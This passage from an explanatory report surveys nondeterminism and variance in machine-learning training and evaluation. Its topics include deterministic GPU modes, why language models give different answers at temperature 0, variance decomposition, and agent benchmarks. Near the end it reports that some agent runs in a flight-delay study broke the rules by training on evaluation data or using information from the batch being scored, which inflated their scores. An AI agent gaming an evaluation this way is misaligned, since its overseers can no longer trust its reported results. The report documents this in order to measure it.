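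Results for single categories varied far more. The best of the 16 classifiers recognised 19 of the 21 camels in the test set and the worst recognised 8. Pham and colleagues also surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, of whom 83.8% were unaware or unsure that software and hardware could cause any such variation. The 2.9-point gap is the worst case across many combinations of library versions that are now long out of date, so it is a poor guide to what a team should expect today.

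### How a last-digit difference grows

Suppose two runs are identical until one parameter differs in its last digit. At the next training step, that difference slightly changes the network's output, which changes the error and therefore the adjustment to almost every other parameter. Each later step starts from two slightly different networks and adds to the difference.

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, describe an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one parameter by the smallest amount the machine can represent led to substantially different performance. Every source of randomness Summers and Dinneen tested had a similar effect. This would explain why seeding did so little for the large network in the 2020 study, because rounding differences would have been enough to bring back the variation that the seeds had removed. Coakley and Gundersen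 also cite Zhuang and colleagues, who concluded that controlling randomness in only one part of the hardware and software does not reduce the overall variation.

The timing of the disturbance also matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, and changed one copy slightly. They then trained both copies to the end with deterministic operations and the same examples in the same order. To see whether the copies had reached the same solution, they measured how much the training error rose for networks part-way between the two. A large rise means the copies reached different solutions.

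Early in training, changing a single parameter was enough to make copies of a network diverge, but the same change later had little effect. The copies' parameters did not move apart exponentially, as they would in a textbook chaotic system. Networks already trained on another task were far more stable than new ones, though this varied by task, and extra pretraining made some language models less stable. A nondeterministic operation can therefore have the most effect at the start of training from scratch. If two runs diverge only near the end, their hashes will differ, but the networks will be much the same.

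### What deterministic modes do and do not guarantee

PyTorch has one main switch for deterministic operations, and its *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* page lists what the switch affects. With the switch on, PyTorch uses the deterministic version of an operation if there is one and stops with an error if the operation is known to have none. The error names the operation that needs replacing. Users can choose to get warnings instead, but PyTorch then runs the nondeterministic version, and a team that misses the warning will think the run is more deterministic than it is. Some GPU operations also require a particular environment variable to be set.

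PyTorch's deterministic setting does not seed the generators or control how the program loads its data, and it can't detect every case in which parallel writes collide in memory. According to PyTorch's documentation, the setting is not always enough to make a program reproducible. The guarantee also covers only one combination of software and hardware, so results may differ across PyTorch releases, across platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with the same seed.

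Chip makers set similar limits. NVIDIA does not guarantee bit-identical results from the same linear-algebra function on different GPU generations or with a different number of threads. Intel's CPU library has a mode that gives identical results from run to run under certain conditions. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the program, processor instructions and number of threads must all stay the same, and fixing the instructions can more than halve the speed.

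Determinism does not always slow training that much. The medical study reports that PyTorch's global switch adds 20–30% to training time. In one of its networks, though, the researchers found the single nondeterministic step, part of the backward pass, and replaced only that, which added about 1%. It makes sense to use the global switch to find the nondeterministic operations and then decide whether to keep it on.

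Identical output on different kinds of hardware takes much more work. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any training step exactly on an NVIDIA or Apple GPU or an ordinary processor. They had to make several changes:

- Every sum uses one fixed order on all hardware.
- Multiplying two numbers and adding a third always rounds twice. Some chips can do both in one instruction and round once, which may give a different last digit.
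- Extremely small numbers become zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs discard them.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence. Ordinary generators on the three kinds of chip produce three different sequences from the same seed.
- The order of the training data does not depend on the number of GPUs.

Replaying the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues published the model's state every 100 steps, which lets volunteers each check a few steps. The complete run reduces to a single hash. The general rule was to make every device copy the behaviour of the least capable one, which slows the others somewhat. NVIDIA now offers a similar option for individual sums. It sorts the numbers into a fixed set of size ranges before adding them, which gives the same result on different GPUs.

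### Why a language model gives different answers at temperature 0

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before choosing each one it calculates a probability for every possible token. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should get identical answers.

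Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes such differences to rounding and the order in which parallel threads run. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage that appears in the paper and calls this explanation incomplete. A trained language model answering questions normally uses no atomic additions, whose order can vary between runs, and the lab got the same result every time when it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU. But when it calculated one row of the result alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, the row's values differed.

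On a hosted service, the batch changes between runs. The server processes requests from many users together to save time, and GPU routines divide up their sums differently depending on the number of requests. The server would give the same answers if it received the same set of requests again. But a user cannot control what other people send, so to that user the answer changes at random. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes the same dependence on the batch in image-generation models.

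Rounding changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model wrote "have". The rest of the output then builds on that different word, so models that reason at length before answering have more chances to diverge.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in three number formats, using 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model on a competition mathematics test, the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 points in bf16, a widely used 16-bit format, and zero in the 32-bit format. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in bf16 was only 1.04 points.

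Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when individual answers change. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same 1,319 school mathematics problems three times on SGLang, a program for serving language models. They sent the problems 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Someone who wants only the average can probably ignore these changes on a test like this, but they matter to anyone who studies individual answers.

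Sending requests one at a time does not always solve the problem either. Servers often cache the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* compared answers with and without this reuse on multi-step tasks, again at temperature 0. Repeated runs without reuse matched in every token, but with reuse, one model's outputs differed from the recalculated ones in 37.4% of tasks when the server stored the model's parameters in 16 bits, and in 82.5% when it stored them in four. Restoring the cache to the same state made the outputs repeatable again, so a test has to reset it or switch it off before each run.

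### The fixes and their cost in speed

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU routines to be *batch-invariant*, meaning that they add a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For example, the new routine always adds 1,000 items in three blocks of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual method might use four blocks of 250 or another division, depending on the load. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The first version slowed a test workload from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved version took 42.

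LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built these routines into their software, with an average slowdown of about 34%. They also made answers at higher temperatures repeatable by calculating the random part of each choice from the request's seed. They recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

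Their test used a small model on one GPU, and the slowdown is greater on larger systems. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant routines cut the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. Xin and colleagues tested two larger models on four GPUs and found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

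Much of the newer work tries to keep the fast routines. *CoRun* pads batches to a fixed shape, since most standard routines give a request the same result anywhere in a batch of the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size and shape. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text quickly, checks it against a fixed order of addition and redoes any tokens that don't match. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server chooses among routines according to the batch. Their system fixes that choice in advance and takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. It has to be tuned to the expected traffic, and the results match only with the same model, hardware and settings.

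Calculating in 32 bits is a simpler option. Yuan and colleagues wrote a version that stores the parameters in 16 bits to save memory but does all the arithmetic in 32. This makes rounding errors too small to change most choices, but it does not guarantee identical answers.

Developers also want exact repeatability because it can make training more stable. In reinforcement learning, a server generates answers and a separate program uses them to adjust the model, assuming both calculate the same probabilities. When the probabilities differed, Xin and colleagues saw the model's average reward fall from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps. With matching arithmetic, the reward reached 0.843.

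People who use a hosted model can't turn on any of these modes unless the provider offers them. They can run an open model on their own server, or treat the differences as random variation and average over several runs.

### Would existing checks notice a change?

Even a team that follows the whole procedure may later change a setting by accident. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, tested whether the checks in published research code would catch this. Shulepov chose 39 cases and made one deliberate change in each:

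- adding 1 to a random seed
- letting a library update beyond its fixed version
- no longer keeping the proportions of each category equal when splitting the data
- adding one more fold to cross-validation, which tests a method on several different parts of the data in turn

Shulepov fixed the list of projects, changes and checks before running anything. Only 13 of the 39 cases ran at first, largely because libraries and other software had changed since the projects were written. Restoring older environments raised this to 24. One of the 24 changes turned out to have no effect, and the existing checks caught two of the other 23. Both were library updates in the main group of 29 cases.

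The sample is small, and the result does not mean that the other projects are irreproducible. Many of the checks were tutorials or examples with a different purpose. But in the main group, 22 of the 29 checks only required the program to finish, and none compared a result with a stored reference value. Such a check can't detect a new seed. If the project had saved a hash of its predictions and compared it after every change, it would have caught any change that altered them, as long as the hardware and software stayed the same.

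### Symptoms and likely causes

Finding the first point where two runs differ helps explain why they disagree. The team can hash the starting parameters, the first batch of images, and the parameters after steps 1, 10 and 100 in both runs, then compare the hashes. If the first batch differs, the team has no reason to investigate the GPU.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The starting parameters differ | a generator without a seed | seed PyTorch, Python, NumPy and any other library that uses random numbers |
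| The starting parameters match but the first batch differs | unseeded or badly ordered data loading | seed the loading processes, or load with one process |
| The first batch matches but the parameters differ after a few steps | a nondeterministic operation, or cuDNN choosing another routine | turn off cuDNN's timing feature and make PyTorch stop with errors |
| The scores match but the parameter hashes differ | rounding differences too small to change the score | compare individual predictions, then look for the first step that differs |
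| Runs match on one machine but not on another | a different GPU, driver, library version or number of threads | compare the environment records, or accept a justified numerical range |
| Results change with the number of GPUs | a different order of data or of addition between GPUs | keep the number fixed, or make the data order independent of it |
| A language model repeats its answers when idle but not when busy | the batch of other requests | use a batch-invariant mode or a fixed batch shape |
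| A language model's answer changes when someone sends the same prompt again | saved results from earlier prompts | switch off or reset the cache |
| Old code no longer runs | libraries have changed | rebuild the recorded environment before editing the code |

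## Measuring how much results vary from run to run

Once the team can get 91.2% on every rerun, it can find out how much each random choice matters by letting that choice vary and keeping everything else fixed:

1. Give each source of randomness its own seed, so that the order of the training examples, for instance, can change while the starting parameters stay the same.
2. Train many times, changing only one of these seeds, and record every score.
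3. Calculate the standard deviation of the scores.
4. Do the same for every other source.
5. Vary all the sources together to get the total variation, then vary none of them to see how much numerical noise is left.

For $k$ scores $Y_1, \dots, Y_k$ with average $\bar{Y}$, the standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(Y_i - \bar{Y})^2}$$

Suppose the team varies only the starting parameters and gets 91.2, 90.8, 91.0, 91.4 and 90.6. The average is 91.0, the squared differences from it add up to 0.40, and $s$ is the square root of 0.40/4, or about 0.32 points.

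Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the relative error of $s$ from $k$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{2(k-1)}$, or 35% for five runs and 5% for 200. The true standard deviation here could easily be 0.2 or 0.5.

In reinforcement learning, an average of five runs can be unreliable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with the same hyperparameters but different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of two different algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some reported the average of only the best runs.

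In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed gave 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points, and Picard noted that selective conferences accept papers for improvements of that size. The gap between best and worst grows with the number of seeds, however, and 10,000 draws from a bell curve with this standard deviation would typically span about 1.8 points, so the extreme seeds are about as far out as expected. Picard was more worried that researchers who keep adjusting a method and retain the best version are unknowingly searching for a lucky seed.

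Scores from repeated runs don't always follow a bell curve. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, on image classification and on forecasting of time series such as electricity prices. Many distributions were lopsided or had long tails, especially in forecasting, where unusually bad runs were nearly three times as common as in image classification. Readers can't see such runs from a standard deviation alone, so a team should publish every score as well.

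### The sources and their sizes

A single seed for the whole program lumps its random choices together. To separate them, researchers vary the following:

| Source | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Training and test sample | which examples the program trains on and which it is tested on |
| Initial weights | the starting values of the parameters |
| Data order | the order in which the program sees the training examples |
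| Data augmentation | the random changes to training examples, such as flipping or shifting an image |
| Dropout | which parts of the network the program switches off at random during training |
| Hyperparameter search | the random choices of the search, or the exact range of values it covers |
| Numerical noise | nothing: repeat the run with every seed fixed |

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured all of these on five tasks in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Two were classifying photographs from CIFAR-10 and marking the objects in a photograph. Two more used the language model BERT to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). In the fifth, a small network predicted whether protein fragments bind to an immune system molecule.

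To vary the data, they used the *bootstrap*, drawing each training set at random from the available examples and putting each example back after drawing it, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They tested on the examples left out. For each source of variation, they ran the training 200 times with different seeds and kept the other sources fixed. They measured the numerical noise with another 200 runs in which every seed was fixed.

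Hyperparameter searches needed a separate experiment because each search involves many training runs. Bouthillier and colleagues tested random search, grid search and Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next values to try. They ran each type of search 20 times independently, with up to 200 trials per search and everything else fixed. Grid search has no random choices, so they shifted its range of values slightly each time.

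Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data caused the most variance in results. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. Hyperparameter searches caused on average about as much variance as the initial weights, although most researchers search once and treat the chosen values as fixed. Repeating the search for every run takes so much compute that Bouthillier and colleagues also tested a procedure that searches only once.

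They then compared the total variation with the published records for CIFAR-10 and SST-2 and found it was about as large as the typical improvement from one record to the next. Some of the claimed improvements were too small to distinguish from chance.

The bootstrap changes the training and test sets together, so the experiment doesn't show directly which matters more. Other studies have also found large effects from the choice of data. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) used three seeds both for training and for choosing which problems to hold out for testing. Each domain had only five to ten problems, and two of the seeds happened to hold out the same ones. Scores from those two seeds differed by 1.5 points, purely because of training randomness. The seed that held out other problems gave a score 11.0 points away.

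### Why the sources don't add up

Bouthillier and colleagues found that the variances from each source do not add up to the total, as they would if each source contributed its own share. *Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023), an early version of a paper on the same question, helps explain why. Jordan wrote a CIFAR-10 training program with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, and trained networks for different lengths of time.

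After 64 passes through the training data, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three sources of randomness varied, so fixing the other two sources made almost no difference. In short training runs, the sources did contribute separately. After four passes, the standard deviation was 0.38 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.45 when all three sources did.

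Jordan also multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of a long training run. The resulting network disagreed with the unchanged one on 5.14% of test images, while two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that every source of nondeterminism they tested had a similar effect.

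The seed-controlled sources of variation are hard to rank against one another. Earlier studies disagreed about whether data order or initial weights mattered more, perhaps partly because they used different training lengths or learning rates. The choice of data differs from these sources because it changes what the network can learn and which questions it is tested on.

### Noise from a finite test set

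A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different score even for the same trained model. The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a trained model has probability $p$ of being right on any one item, and its errors are independent. The number of correct answers on $n$ items then has variance $np(1-p)$. The accuracy is that number divided by $n$, so its variance is $p(1-p)/n$ and its standard deviation is

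$$\sigma_{\text{test}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For two of the tasks in the 2021 study, the formula gives noise of 0.29 points on CIFAR-10 (91% accuracy on 10,000 images) and about 2.85 points on RTE (66% accuracy on 277 items). A one-point improvement on RTE is therefore only about a third of the noise. For the team with 1,000 test images and 91% accuracy, the formula gives 0.9 points. Halving the noise takes four times as many test items.

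Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula agreed well with the spread they observed when they resampled the data for the three classification tasks. This suggests that most of the variation from resampling came from having few test items rather than from differences between training sets.

The formula gives too small a value if errors are related. If the 1,000 images were ten frames from each of 100 videos, a model that misjudged one frame would probably misjudge the other nine from that video, and the test set would carry little more information than 100 separate images.

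Many fields have only small datasets. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found that of the most used 20% of datasets on OpenML, an online collection, more than half had fewer than 1,000 examples. If a researcher keeps 200 examples for testing and measures 91% accuracy, that accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from the choice of test examples alone.

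### Splitting the variance of a score in two

Differences between trained models and noise from the test set both affect a score. To separate them, let $q$ be a trained model's *true accuracy*, the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of similar items. Its score on a particular test set is

$$Y = q + e$$

where $e$ is the error from testing on only $n$ items. Whatever the value of $q$, the error $e$ averages to zero over possible test sets, so it is uncorrelated with $q$ and the variances add. Given $q$, the variance of $e$ is $q(1-q)/n$. If the method's average accuracy is $p$ and its trained models don't differ too much, then

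$$\text{Var}(Y) \approx \sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of true accuracy from one run to the next. Eve and colleagues use the same split and call the two parts training instability and evaluation noise.

Take a method that averages 91% and whose trained models differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points:

| Test items | Noise from the test set (points) | Standard deviation of a single score (points) |
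|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

A larger test set reduces test-set noise but can't bring the standard deviation of a single score below 0.3. To estimate the method's average more precisely than that, the team has to average several runs. But if all the runs use the same 1,000 items, much of the test-set noise remains after averaging, because unusually easy items raise every run's score.

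The relative size of the two sources of variance differs between experiments. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers comparing ways of training a language model realised they had never checked whether the same recipe gave the same score twice. They retrained with the same data and settings, changing only the seed, which controlled the initial values of some parameters and the order of the data. The variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the benchmark's limited number of questions. An error bar covering only the questions would have included a third of the total variance and been too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

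### Jordan's case that the variation is harmless

The standard deviation from rerunning a method on one test set is not quite $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, because some test items are borderline and each trained model gets different ones right by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023, final version) finds that this luck accounts for nearly all the variation on CIFAR-10.

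Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times, each for 64 passes over the training data. Test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and some random seeds gave more than 95%. To find out whether those seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The top quarter of networks on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the highest-scoring network on the first half was not above average on the second.

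The errors also turned out to be nearly independent. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two were unrelated, 21.97% of networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Jordan could therefore treat each image as a biased coin. Let $c_i$ be the share of networks that are right about image $i$. Independent coins would give the scores a variance of

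$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(1-c_i)$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.145 points, against 0.149 measured. Jordan subtracted this variance from the measured one and applied a small correction, which gives an estimate of $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$. The result was a $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ of only 0.033 points.

Combining these figures with the test-set formula divides the uncertainty of a single CIFAR-10 score into three parts. The last row shows what remains of the formula's 0.23 points after removing the part due to chance on borderline images.

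| Part | Standard deviation (points) | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy differs between trained models | 0.033 | averaging more runs |
| Each model's luck with borderline images | 0.145 | averaging more runs, or a larger test set |
| Which images happened to be in the test set | 0.18 | a larger test set |

Jordan first subtitled the paper "Variance Between Runs of Neural Network Training is Harmless and Inevitable". The argument for "inevitable" depends on *calibration*. Among the images that 30–40% of trained networks label as cats, about 30–40% are cats. The networks must then disagree about these images, and each will be right about some of them by chance. Jordan proved that for calibrated networks with two categories, the variance on a test set of $n$ items is about the error rate divided by $2n$, if $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is small. An 8% error rate on 10,000 items gives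 a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The formula's predictions were close to the measured values on 511 two-category tasks, which Jordan made by dividing the CIFAR-10 categories into two groups in different ways.

Variation between runs is harmless for someone who wants a single good network for images like those it was trained on. Any seed will do, and retraining until the test score rises is a waste of time. But the variation does matter to someone comparing methods by their published scores. If the same CIFAR-10 method is run twice, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points, even though the networks are almost equally good. Jordan notes that the top two methods on this benchmark have been less than one point apart for most of its history.

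Jordan also found cases where the networks themselves differed. After only four passes through the training data, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ was 0.52 points. Jordan also adapted two sizes of BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same, 1,000 times each. The estimated $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, so rerunning the larger model and keeping the best version does help. $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ was also higher when the test data differed from the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. The final version of the paper has a more neutral title and presents these cases as limits to its claim.

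### Variance-component analysis

Varying one source of variation at a time takes many runs and can't show whether two sources interact, for example whether a learning rate that suits one training set fails on another. *Variance-component analysis* uses one set of runs in which several sources vary to estimate how much variation each contributes.

The simplest case has two levels, the training set and the seed. Suppose the team draws four different training sets and trains five times on each, with different seeds. The average scores for the four training sets are 90.4, 91.0, 91.6 and 91.0, and the standard deviation within each group of five is 0.3. The variance of the four averages is 0.24. Part of this comes from the seeds, because an average of five runs has a variance of 0.3²/5, or 0.018. The rest, 0.222, is the estimated variance from the choice of training set. For a single run, the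 variance from seeds is 0.3², or 0.09, so about 71% of the total variance comes from the training set.

For more complicated designs, researchers use a *linear mixed-effects model*. It treats some influences as *fixed effects*, whose individual sizes matter, such as the difference between two particular methods. Others are *random effects*, such as seeds or training sets, which stand for a larger population and matter only for the spread they cause. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, apply this to language tasks. If a program processes every test sentence $s$ under every setting $r$ of some hyperparameter, each score is

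$$Y = \mu + \nu_s + \nu_r + \varepsilon$$

where $\nu_s$ is the effect of the sentence, $\nu_r$ is the effect of the setting, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, including any interaction between the two. The total variance is then $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{\text{res}}^2$, and software estimates each part.

Hagmann and colleagues prefer to analyse the variation rather than remove it. In particular, they ask whether one method's advantage depends on properties of the data, such as how hard a text is to read.

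They also calculate a *reliability coefficient*, the variance between sentences divided by the total variance. Researchers set different thresholds for it, such as 80%, or 75% for "good" and 90% for "excellent". The coefficient depends on the sentences as well as on the noise, so it needs careful interpretation. If the variance between sentences is 8 and all other variance is 2, reliability is 80%. If the sentences are more uniform and the variance between them is only 2, reliability falls to 50%, even though the program is just as noisy.

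In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), researchers collected three separate batches of training data and trained eight times on each, for three tasks. The choice of batch explained about 16–22% of the variance on the two easier tasks and 48% on the hardest. The training seed explained at most 10%, and repeating the evaluation added no variance. Most of the remaining variance was between runs and had no identified cause.

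Three batches are very few for estimating a variance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade the writing of language learners, gives an example using simulated ratings from three models, each with four prompts. The estimated variance between models was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Repeating one setup also isn't enough to measure how much results vary. In the same data, five repeated runs agreed closely, but the strictest model gave an average rating of 2.41 and the most lenient 2.97, and the averages for the four prompts lay between 2.47 and 3.04.

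Differences between runs can matter even when they explain little of the variance. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) analyzes repeated runs of language models on reasoning problems. Repetition explained only 0.6% of the variance in its comparison of models and 1.2% in its comparison of prompting strategies. These are shares of the variance between individual answers, which is large because some problems are much harder than others. The repetition effect also includes only shifts that affect a whole run, while luck on single problems falls into the quarter of the variance left unexplained. The standard deviation between complete runs is still the figure to use for the average score.

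### Measurements on AI agents

A language-model agent's score can change from run to run, even though nobody retrains the model. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools and works in many steps, inside a program called a scaffold or harness that runs the tools and passes back the results. Bouthillier and colleagues wrote that when someone else controls a finished model, the test data are the only remaining source of variation, but agents have since made this untrue.

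Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary from run to run on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the standard deviation and in one case raised it from 0.7 to 1.2. They conclude that a reported gain of two or three points from a single run may be chance.

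In one task, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 produced identical text for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run went on to search a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The other searched the whole folder and solved the task. Such small differences can decide whether a run succeeds. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Given five attempts per task, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

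These standard deviations don't include variation from the choice of benchmark tasks, because all the runs used the same 500. The best agent at its usual temperature solved 63.5% of tasks with one of the scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The test-set formula gives 2.2 points for a fresh set of 500 tasks. The spread between reruns is smaller because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. The smaller figure is enough to support a claim about this benchmark, but the larger one is necessary for a claim about software repairs in general.

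In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents the single task of improving a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They paired three agents with two models each and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same data, instructions and computing budget.

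The median standard deviation within an agent-model pairing was 0.0107. The averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095, so the choice of agent and model affected a single run's result less than chance did. If two agents were compared on the same model with three runs each, the weaker agent would come out ahead 28–44% of the time. Ranking them reliably would take tens of runs or more.

Almost none of this variation came from the test set. Scoring noise on a million flights was about 0.0005, which accounted for roughly 0.2% of the variance between runs. Training the same finished program again changed its score by only about 0.0002. The scores varied mainly because the agents wrote different programs. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 case, by contrast, the trained networks were almost equally good and the test set caused most of the uncertainty. A team deciding whether to pay for more test data or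 more runs first needs to know which source causes more of its variation.

The experiment covers only one task, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could not stop the companies hosting the models from changing them during the experiment. The spread also depends on the test data, and was about half as large on flights from the following year.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, five by training on data that the agents were supposed to use only for evaluation, and five by using information from the whole batch of flights being scored. The seven highest scores came from these runs. Including them raised the median standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133. A run that breaks the rules doesn't repeat the method faithfully, so its score contains a systematic shift. Counting that shift as random variation makes the method look noisier than it is. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found these runs by checking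 every agent's code. Checking only the runs with unusual scores would have missed some, because the rule-breaking runs scored as low as 0.7116, below every pairing's average.

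## Reducing the variation in a reported result

A team that has measured how much its scores vary can either make single runs differ less, so that anyone who trains the classifier once gets a score close to the average of 91.0%, or leave the runs as they are and estimate that average more precisely. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average of nine independent runs has a standard deviation of only 0.1, but the standard deviation of single runs is still 0.3. A hospital that plans to train one classifier cares about the variation between single runs, while a researcher who claims that the method averages 91% needs a precise estimate of the average.

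Fixing the seed does not reduce the variation between seeds, because it only repeats the result that one seed happened to give. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) lists fixing a seed for "replicability" among the risky uses of seeds in language processing. Bethard accepts searching for a good seed, as researchers do for a good learning rate, but Jordan's experiments suggest that such a search gains little after long training.

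### Making single runs differ less

Longer training can reduce the scatter, as it did in Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments. A team can also use an *ensemble*, which Bethard lists among the proposed remedies. It trains several networks with different seeds and averages their predicted probabilities, so a chance error by one network on a borderline image has less effect. *Weight averaging* averages parameters instead, such as the values a network passes through late in training, and produces a single network.

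Ensembling reduces variation but changes the method. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and to use as a single network, and its average accuracy may differ. If a team builds an ensemble for its own method and trains the rival method only once, the gap between the scores includes any effect of ensembling. To see how much the ensemble's results vary, the team has to build several ensembles, and five ensembles of five networks take 25 training runs.

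### Averaging independent runs

Averaging leaves the method alone. If $k$ independent runs each have variance $\sigma^2$, their sum has variance $k\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$, so the average has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Halving the standard deviation of the average therefore takes four times as many runs.

The formula holds only if the runs share no random choices. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) warns students against treating a million data packets from one run of a network simulator as a million independent measurements. All the packets share one network layout and one seed, so they amount to a single experiment.

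The same mistake is easier to miss in machine learning. A team splits its data once, searches for hyperparameters once, and trains with 100 different seeds. All 100 scores share the luck of that split and that search. Write the score of run $i$ as

$$Y_i = \mu + c + e_i$$

where $c$ is the luck that all the runs share and $e_i$ is the luck of run $i$ alone. Let $\rho$ (rho) be the share of the single-run variance $\sigma^2$ that comes from $c$. It is also the correlation between any two runs. The average of $k$ runs then has variance

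$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

More runs shrink the first term, but the second grows towards $\rho\sigma^2$ and stays there. With $\rho$ = 0.25, the variances are as follows, in multiples of $\sigma^2$:

| Runs | Variance of the average, independent runs | Variance of the average, correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
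| 100 | 0.01 | 0.2575 |

A hundred correlated runs tell the team slightly less than four independent ones.

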